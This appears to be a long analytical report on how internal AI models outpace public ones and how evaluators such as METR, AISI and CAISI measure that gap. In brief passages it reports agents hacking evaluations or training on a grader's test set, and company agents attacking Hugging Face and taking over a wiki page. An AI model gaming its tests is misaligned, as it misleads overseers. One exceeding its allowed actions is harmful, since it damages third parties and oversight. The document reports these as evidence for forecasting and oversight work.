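Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has public and private versions, which offer a rare chance to see what a public summary leaves out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read the private version, which Brinsa says put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to do its own calculation for one of the company's leading indicators and got an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

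The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to a twofold speedup. Someone who took it to mean a speedup of 1.5, for example, would have thought that a year of Anthropic's research achieved what would have taken 18 months at the old pace. At 1.97, it would be almost 24 months. No estimate of this kind is accurate to 2%, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only for which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

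Cotra explains that under the July version of Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models that existed on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

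By early November, Anthropic had changed its wording. Cotra quotes its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment, concludes that the company has already crossed the threshold. Research may have sped up between August and November, but Anthropic was also now writing for investors, who can sue a company that plays down a risk in a share filing.

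The February edition had also drawn criticism before the August report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected the company to change the public text afterwards. Recording which version of a report a figure comes from is therefore useful, as it is with a model.

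### Reasons to report high or low

Publicity is the clearest reason to report a high figure. A striking result can attract customers, investors and new staff, and it costs little to run a model at its most expensive setting for an announcement, as OpenAI did with o3. Selection also inflates reports, even when everyone is honest, because staff tell their colleagues when a model does something remarkable but overlook ordinary failures. Anthropic saw this with the early claims about Mythos Preview and noted that it had followed up only the positive ones.

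Secrecy is the clearest reason for a developer to report a low figure or none. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions to the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Details of a new training method might help a rival, but a benchmark score alone reveals much less, so secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold methods than scores.

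Regulation and a company's own policies can also give developers a reason to report low figures. A developer that reports crossing a threshold may have to add safeguards, delay a model or face questions from governments. When a developer describes a result in words, asking for the underlying number is more useful the closer the estimate is to a threshold.

Some reports are subject to both pressures at once. OpenAI's September report came days after the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra and weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Announcing a research intern could impress investors, but at that time it could also alarm legislators. Fortune also reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki page. A company that reports on one subject in detail may still leave out others.

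Applying the same discount to all developers' figures would be a mistake because the pressures on developers conflict. A benchmark score in a launch announcement is more likely to be too high to compare fairly with public models' scores, while a cautious statement that a model falls just below a policy threshold is more likely to understate its capabilities. The direction of the error is less clear for an index that a company calculates by a fixed method and publishes on a schedule, but changes in the index are probably more reliable than its level.

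### Adding an internal result to a trend

The following procedure turns an internal result into a correction, or shows that it can't support one.

1. **Fix the model version.** Find out whether the score belongs to an early checkpoint, the final model or a version without safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Mythos Preview system card on the final snapshot with safeguards in place, but it marked some exceptions.
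2. **Fix the date.** For a model that was never released, METR's choice is a good one: the day it became available to most of the company's employees. If only the date of the report is known, treat it as the latest possible date.
3. **Fix the computing and the tools.** On an Anthropic test of speeding up code for AI chips, Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Mythos Preview managed 399 times with the standard scaffold. A comparison of the second and third figures would put the older model ahead.
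4. **Fix the scoring.** Check that the problem set is the same, and whether the score is a best attempt or an average. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, mostly of identical code, and recorded a lucky 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its stable median was about 7.58. Check also for cheating. In another test, the model found the grader's test set and trained on it, and Anthropic left out those runs.
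5. **Find a released model measured the same way.** This matters more than any other step, because the correction depends on the difference between the two models. If there is no such model, the result may show that something stronger exists, but it can't show how much stronger.
6. **Widen the interval** to allow for choices that the developer made and did not report.

With a released model as an anchor, the internal model's place on the public scale is

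$$\hat{C}_{\text{int}} = C_{\text{rel}} + k\,(A_{\text{int}} - A_{\text{rel}})$$

$C_{\text{rel}}$ is the released model's public score, and the two $A$ terms are the scores of the internal and released models on the company's own index. The factor $k$ converts points on the company's index into points on the public scale. It can be estimated from pairs of released models scored on both.

For example, suppose a released model has an ECI of 160 and the internal model is 5 points ahead of it on the company's index. Other released models suggest that one company point is worth half a public point, so the internal model belongs at 162.5 and the capability gap is 2.5 points. If the 5-point difference is uncertain by 2 points either way, that adds 1 public point of error. If $k$ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, that adds another. An allowance of 2 points for unreported choices is a guess, but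 zero would be a worse one. If the three errors are independent, they combine to

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.4$$

The gap is then 2.5 points, with a range from about zero to 5. Uncertainty in the released model's public score does not widen this range, because an error in that score shifts the estimates for both models by the same amount. But any estimate of the internal model's absolute level must include that uncertainty.

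The corrected point should not simply go on the end of a public series. Suppose the public frontier rises steadily at 14 points a year and an internal model is 90 days, or 3.5 points, ahead. Replacing the last public point with the internal one makes the final year's rise 17.5 points, which looks 25% faster than the year before only because the series has switched from released models to internal ones. A single internal result can correct the level of the series, but correcting the slope takes internal results from at least two dates, and preferably from the whole period.

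The same caution applies when an outside body publishes the figures. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own benchmark scores for its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. A forecaster who treats Anthropic's scores and METR's summary as separate evidence counts most of the information twice.

### What developers could disclose

Most of these steps fail for lack of simple facts that a company already has. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes questions for developers to answer about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The questions cover any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too.

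On capabilities, they would ask how an internal model is related to public ones, how it scores on a few public benchmarks, and what share of the company's internal inference compute goes to internal models. They would also ask broadly how its abilities differ from public models', for instance whether there has been a step change in cybersecurity. That last question is one of four they would put first if companies won't answer everything. The other three are about which behaviours a company monitors for, what safeguards it has, and what proportion of the changes to its training systems human experts review.

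The benchmark scores are not on the short list, although they would help a tracker most. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering, but acknowledge that both may be close to saturation. They also considered asking how many internal models are in use, how long each has been deployed and what time horizons its tasks have, but judged these less important. That may be right for overseeing safety, but the length of deployment is one of the most valuable facts on the list for estimating the true frontier, because it would replace most of the guesswork about release lags.

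Under one proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The second condition is important because, on a fixed 90-day schedule, a model with a 45-day release lag would have an even chance of reaching the public before the next report. But each company would have to decide for itself what counts as significant, and frequent changes could tempt it to rush its reports.

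The main objection is confidentiality. The share of computing that goes to internal models could reveal a company's research strategy, and rivals might respond to a sudden rise by speeding up their own automated research. Disclosing which family a model belongs to could also reveal that a new training run had taken place. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can delay publication slightly, publish rounded or normalised figures, and give the details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators.

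Anthropic's August report comes close to testing that answer, with mixed results. An evaluator saw the private version and corrected the impression left by the public one, but only after almost three months. Until then, the public had a summary that left out the most useful number. A public summary would work better if it had to include the central estimate and its range, even when the evidence behind them stays private.

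The objection that reporting would cost too much is harder to assess, because Charnock and colleagues did not measure the time, staff and money it would take. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company builds an inventory of its internal models, and later reports to be fairly cheap for developers that already write system cards. Hard agentic tests such as RE-Bench would still be burdensome because they need a lot of computing and careful set-up. Reporting deployment dates and a comparison with one named public model would be much easier.

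Even a complete report could be wrong. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders without access to the models can't confirm what a developer writes, and that a company could understate its models' capabilities. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That risk would deter companies from reporting false numbers more than from wording their statements carefully, and the public wording in August was carefully chosen.

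## Using evaluators who are given access inside companies

Developers' own figures are hard to trust partly because nobody outside the company has seen the models or the data. An outside evaluator with inside access can remove some of that doubt. In spring 2026, METR tested the best internal models of four companies, and from August to October it studied the pace of progress at Anthropic. The spring tests mainly help correct level bias, because they compare internal and public models at one date, while the Anthropic study is more useful for slope bias.

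### Testing four companies' internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast progress was. METR measured frontier capabilities as part of a broader assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

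METR's evaluation is close to what an estimate of the true frontier needs. METR ran its own tests, covered four leading companies in the same month, and included models whether or not anyone planned to release them. It also tested public models for comparison. But it relied on each company to identify its most capable model, and might not have known if a company had a stronger checkpoint in the middle of training.

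For its evidence on capabilities, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It combines the results with what the companies reported about their use of agents and with public information about how AI performs in practice.

It found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code faster. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. They could complete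 tasks that would take people weeks.

These findings don't show how far ahead the internal models were, since a public model might have managed some of the same projects. METR also found that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, sometimes by hacking the evaluation, which would inflate a simple count of successes.

### The lead in time horizons

Measuring the gap between public and internal models requires the same scale for both. In the exercise, the public frontier's reported 50% time horizon was about 12 hours (interval 5 to 61 hours), and METR judged the best internal horizon to be 16 hours or more. The reported 80% horizons were 1.5 hours for the public frontier and 3 to 4 hours for internal models.

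METR's executive summary contains none of these numbers, so they are best treated as unconfirmed. The 50% figures are consistent with METR's separate results for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) and for Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. The 80% figures lack that support, so any lead calculated from them is provisional.

If horizons double every $D$ days, the lead in days of progress is

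$$\text{lead} = D\,\log_2\frac{h_{\text{internal}}}{h_{\text{public}}}$$

With the 105-day doubling time used earlier, the reported figures give these leads:

| Success rate | Public horizon | Internal horizon | Doublings | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | At least 16 hours | At least 0.42 | At least 44 days |
| 80%, lower value | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 1 | 105 days |
| 80%, upper value | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 1.42 | 149 days |

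The results look inconsistent mainly because METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which makes the 44 days only a minimum. A lead of 105 to 149 days would put the internal 50% horizon at 24 to 32 hours, which METR could not distinguish from 16 hours with its tasks. The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it is much shorter, and METR has many more tasks of three or four hours than of thirty.

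The internal models may also have improved more in reliability than in reach. In METR's success curve, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on the slope $\beta$:

$$\frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}} = 4^{1/\beta}$$

For the public frontier the ratio is 8, so $\beta$ is about 0.67. If the internal 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the ratio would be between 4 and 5.3 and $\beta$ between 0.83 and 1. The internal curve would then be steeper, meaning the models had become much more dependable on tasks of a few hours but only slightly better on very long ones, and no single number of days could describe the lead. Evaluators would need more tasks longer than 16 hours to decide between this explanation and the ceiling.

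Measurement error could also explain much of the difference. The public model's interval, from 5 to 61 hours, is 3.6 doublings wide, or more than a year of progress. The public and internal models attempted many of the same tasks, so some of that error, but probably not all of it, affects both equally.

Later releases provide a rough check. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. If public models stayed on trend, one should have matched the internal models 105 to 149 days later, between 21 May and 4 July. Claude Fable 5, of the same class as Mythos Preview, came out on 9 June, within that range. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had come within a point of Fable 5's ECI score on 23 April, only 77 days after Opus 4.6. The 80% figures may therefore overstate the lead somewhat, at least on a broad index. A lead of two and a half to five months is a better working estimate for March 2026 than 44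 days.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second exercise was a study of one company. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

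The access was deep, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR had tested models itself in the spring, but this time it relied heavily on the company's records. Such a review can uncover selective reporting or weak analysis, but it is much less likely to find a mistake in how Anthropic ran a benchmark months earlier.

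METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year ago, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because METR's spring exercise found that agents were much weaker on tasks with open-ended goals that require judgement.

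The main published evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The year to October 2026 therefore brought as much progress as about 23 months at the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 18 to 34 months.

The ratio also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices. At 1.1, the year would have brought only about 13 months of progress, which is almost no acceleration. The 95% interval covers chance errors within one analysis, while the wider range reflects differences between analyses. A forecaster should allow for both, because the 95% interval alone makes an acceleration look more certain than it is.

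The ratio also depends on the length of the baseline. Cotra says METR compared against the previous twelve months, while Bot Mutiny gives a baseline of 19 months. If progress at Anthropic was unusually slow just before October 2025, a shorter baseline would give a higher ratio from the same recent scores.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very uncertain. On that guess, if progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, other factors alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

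### Unreleased models in the series

The AECI series included unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes separate points for internal models on METR's chart. He argues that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the public models' points alone, but that the internal models' points rule out that explanation.

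A simplified example shows how evaluators with inside access help. The AECI recently rose by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. Suppose one analyst thinks Anthropic has been gaining an extra 14 points a year since October 2025, while another thinks it made a single jump of 7 points and then returned to the old pace. Their predictions match after six months but differ by 7 points after a year. If public models trail internal ones by three months, public scores at the one-year mark reflect only nine months of the faster pace, and the predictions differ by 3.5 points. The gap is twice as large for evaluators who can test internal models, which makes it easier for them to tell the two explanations apart.

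The internal models changed the estimate itself less. Mowshowitz reports that adding the recent ones raised it from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. That difference is small compared with METR's interval. It also doesn't isolate the effect of unreleased models, because the two figures come from different documents and the later one covers more recent progress too. The best test would be to remove only the internal points from METR's data and refit the trend.

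Some of the steepness at the end of the series could come from how the models are dated. METR dates a never-released model to the day it became available to most employees. If the chart dates released models by their release, the newest points have a shorter delay than the older ones, which makes the end of the series too steep. Roughly, if the final internal model appears 45 days earlier than it would have on the old release schedule, a true ratio of 1.7 over a one-year period would rise to about 1.9. METR may have allowed for this, but anyone reusing the chart should check.

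Mowshowitz also quotes a post by Peter Wildeford claiming that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. This claim is probably too strong. If public models largely accounted for the earlier ratio of 1.7, they already showed a substantial acceleration. The internal models add evidence that the acceleration lasted.

### Why all developers together show less acceleration

METR interprets the lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers in two ways, which have opposite implications for Anthropic's 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

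If the earlier scores were too low, the ratio of 1.9 overstates the acceleration. A low score around October 2025 makes the earlier line too flat and the later line too steep. In the simplified example, raising that score by 2 points lowers the ratio to about 1.6, and raising it by 4 points lowers the ratio to 1.4. An error of 4 points is large, equal to about three months of progress at the old pace, but it could still explain part of the difference.

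If other companies had tuned their models more to benchmarks, 1.9 could be closer to the real change. Their earlier scores might have risen faster than their models' general ability, which would make the baseline for all developers too steep and the ratio too low. A good test would compare the companies on new tasks that no developer could have trained towards, using models from before and after October 2025.

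Missing data could also lower the ratio for all developers. METR had access to Anthropic's unreleased models for this assessment, but presumably not to those of its rivals. Suppose every company doubled its pace in October 2025 and the rivals released each model after a three-month delay. Over the following year, the rivals' public scores would reflect three months at the old pace and nine at the new one, for an average ratio of 1.75 instead of 2. This effect could not explain the whole difference.

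The simplest possibility is that progress has sped up more at some companies than at others. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, and including a company with steady progress lowers the combined ratio. For the true frontier, 1.4 is the safer starting point, because using 1.9 assumes either that other leading companies have accelerated as much as Anthropic or that Anthropic will stay in front.

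### What companies could withhold

The terms of access affect how much weight these results deserve. In the spring exercise, METR first prepared a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Until it gave that approval, a company could leave the exercise silently, for any reason. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. They had no right to approve the final industry-wide report, but they saw a draft one week before its planned publication.

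A company's undisclosed withdrawal could bias an estimate of the true frontier more than an estimate of the average company. Suppose four companies' best internal models have horizons of 24, 16, 12 and 10 hours. If the company with the 24-hour model leaves, the measured frontier falls to 16 hours, a drop equal to 61 days of progress at a 105-day doubling time. If any of the others leaves, the measured frontier doesn't change. The company with the strongest model may also have the most to protect. All four named companies stayed in, but readers could not have known if a fifth had started and withdrawn.

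Redaction seems to have mattered less in the spring than in the autumn, but METR noted redactions in the spring report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies also removed some interesting supporting details without any notice in the report. A detail that might not affect a risk conclusion, such as the date when staff first used a model, could still be valuable for estimating the frontier.

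METR admits that it depends on good relationships with the companies. It objected only to fairly serious redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. These were probably reasonable concessions for access, but they remove information that forecasters need, including how the companies compare. When the leading company withholds a model, the public frontier depends on how far behind its closest rival is.

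A reader commenting on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary system, although companies do have some incentive to take part. A favourable assessment is more believable from METR than from the company itself, and a company that left could attract attention if other participants knew.

For the autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redacted material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the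 acceleration.

METR cautions that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz interprets METR's report as meaning that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence, but METR's overall estimate of about 2 (plausible range 1.3 to 3) is close to the published AECI result of 1.9. The redacted evidence evidently did not change the central estimate much or make METR much more certain. The redactions therefore matter less for estimating the current pace than for predicting whether it will last, since they also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

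Anthropic has been loosening its terms for outside evaluators. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, adds that the team has six members, who can use company hardware and offices, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication.

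A company can lose its veto and still keep the right to redact, as the November assessment shows. The new terms also apply to only one company. Anthropic's benchmark data does not show what OpenAI or Google had in October, and a month earlier GPT-6 Astra had scored higher than Anthropic's best public model on Epoch AI's index. Even perfect information about Anthropic would therefore give only a minimum for how capable the strongest models are.

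### Regular assessments that don't wait for a release

Outside testing has usually happened just before a company released a model. METR proposes to assess each company at regular intervals instead. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to study each company as a whole, with evidence from its most advanced models, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. The spring exercise piloted this approach, and METR tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments of the risks from internal AI use, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

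METR proposes regular assessments for safety reasons, since a model can be risky inside a company whether or not it is ever released. The assessments would also fill a gap in public trend data. A tracker that waits for releases misses models like Anthropic's Model 2, and it gets fewer data points when companies start holding models back. Regular assessments could add internal models to series like the public one that Kinniment and colleagues updated 15 days after the Anthropic assessment.

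The results would be less useful as a direct measure of the current frontier. If METR assesses companies every $T$ days and publishes after $p$ days, the average age of its latest published result is

$$\text{average age} = p + \frac{T}{2}$$

METR published the spring report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. If assessments took place every six months with the same delay, the latest result would be 155 days old on average. Most release lags from 2026 were shorter than that, so the best public model would often be stronger than the internal models in the latest report. With assessments every 90 days, each published after a week, the average age would fall to 52 days. The Anthropic assessment came out a week after METR finished its work, so a one-week delay is possible for at least one company.

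A better use of an older assessment is to keep the gap it measured and add it to the current public frontier. If $G(t_0)$ is the capability gap at the last assessment and $P(t)$ is the public frontier today, the estimate of the true frontier is

$$\hat{C}(t) = P(t) + G(t_0)$$

If time horizons double every 105 days, an internal horizon measured six months ago would underestimate the current one by a factor of about 3.3. The gap between public and internal models changes more slowly. Even if release lags had grown by 45 days over those six months, an estimate that applied the old gap to current public models would be too low by a factor of only about 1.35. Measuring the gap requires METR to test public and internal models on the same tasks at each assessment, as the spring exercise partly did.

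Repeated assessments would also show whether the gap is growing, though two would rarely be enough. If each measurement of the gap is uncertain by half a doubling and the errors are independent, the change between two measurements is uncertain by about 0.7 doublings, or 74 days of progress. A second assessment could reveal that companies had started to hold back their best models for many months longer, but it would probably miss an increase of two or three weeks. Time horizons would be of little use for detecting either change unless METR had enough tasks above the old 16-hour ceiling.

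If the dates were fixed, a company could wait until after METR's assessment to give its staff a stronger model, or describe that model as unfinished. METR could reduce this risk by asking for the best model anyone at the company had used since the previous assessment, and the date they first used it. Unannounced dates would also work, but companies would have to keep access ready all year.

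## Using government tests and legally required reports

METR can test internal models only with a company's consent. Governments could compel access by law, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rely on voluntary agreements. So far, lawmakers have mostly required companies to write reports. Officials learn about some models before the public does, but very little of what they learn appears on a public chart.

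### Agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Five large developers have agreed to let it test their models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of 5 May 2026, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms.

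The new agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, so its tests can measure the model itself rather than the weaker product. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, by Rozen, Acharya and Shakil, reports that details of the May agreements also disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. In a letter on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to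 let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

The halt had at least one exception. A letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cites a joint AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that appeared on NIST's website in July. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still reported that the centre had stopped publishing. The centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head.

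The halt probably matters less than it seems for estimating the true frontier. The CAISI reports that Budd and Khanna mention are about Chinese open-weight models, which outsiders can test themselves. These reports help show how far Chinese models trail American ones, but they don't measure how far internal models lead public ones. Selective reporting in the future is a larger concern. If officials block the most alarming results first, the remaining reports will make AI look weaker than it is.

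AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but it is much larger than CAISI. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

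AISI publishes test results for named models, including ones the public cannot use. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, averaged over five runs. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

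The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial control systems.

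These results could overstate or understate the model's abilities. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier than a well-protected network. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit.

In mid-May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes scores of 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones and 3 out of 10 on Cooling Tower. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the first completions of Cooling Tower are also evidence of improvement, so the newer checkpoint probably was better.

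AISI also estimates how quickly AI cyber capabilities double. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's estimate fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. Over a year, capabilities would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. Adding a restricted model to a chart of mostly public ones can make progress look faster than it is, but that can't fully explain the result, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April. AISI could not yet tell whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump.

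### How much earlier a chart would move

A chart that dates each model by its government test will show changes in capability earlier than one that uses general release, though the difference is small for most models with known dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists access periods from developers' documents. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list and a person spot-checked it, so the dates are useful but not certain.

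| Model | Government test | Result public | General release | Test before general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI access from 22 September 2025 | At launch | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI testing from 13 November 2025 | At launch | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Mythos Preview | Between 24 February and 14 April 2026 | By 14 April 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 56 to 105 days |
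| Newer Mythos checkpoint | By 13 May 2026 | 13 May 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | At least 27 days |

AISI did not give a test date for Mythos Preview, so the range in the table starts with the model's first internal use. It ends on 14 April, by which time The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* had covered the results. The test therefore took place at most 49 days before 14 April. Most of the gain for outsiders came from AISI's decision to publish quickly, at least 56 days before the public got a model of the same class. At 14 ECI points a year, 56 days corresponds to about 2.1 points, compared with only 0.4 for the 11 days for Opus 4.5.

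If $L$ is the release lag and $w$ is the time between the government test and general release, a chart that uses test dates still trails the true frontier by an average of

$$g\,(L-w)$$

If the lag is 90 days and growth is 14 points a year, the gap on an ordinary chart is about 3.5 points. Testing 11 days before release reduces it to 3.0, and testing 30 days before release reduces it to 2.3. Testing early therefore helps much more than recording a late test precisely.

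Late tests are also likely to be worse. AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while CAISI had a one-week window. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The longest recent access period on miclchen's list is METR's for GPT-5, which began four weeks before release. Three days leave little time for elicitation, so a low score from such a test should count for less than a high one.

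### The classified benchmark

A new US process could give officials earlier and more regular results. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to require licences.

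For a model with a restricted release, this window could open much earlier than AISI's usual one. For Mythos Preview, it could have opened on 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic gave partners access and only 12 days after the model's first internal use. The government could have had results for 93 of the 105 days before the general release of Fable 5.

The public might see none of these assessments. The order allows agencies to share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but makes access subject to nondisclosure requirements. The administration finalised the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it had not published the text by 10 September. The test metrics and reporting requirements were also undisclosed, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on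 AI Cyber Tests* (2026).

Even with full publication, the benchmark would measure only cyber capabilities, and an unusually large lead in hacking would not imply an equal lead in other work. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the process also leaves out open-weight models. This omission matters less for tracking the true frontier, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by months.

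Government involvement can also lengthen the release lag. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before a wider release, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it. The government also imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which forced Anthropic to close access to them temporarily. The public frontier can therefore fall, but a chart that carries forward the best score so far will not show the drop.

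### Models with no planned release

Most government testing is tied to a planned release. The executive order counts its 30 days back from the planned release to partners, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never meant to release, has no date to count from. A developer could still show officials such a model voluntarily. CAISI's tests of unreleased models may have included models like this, but NIST did not disclose whether the developers planned to release the models it tested.

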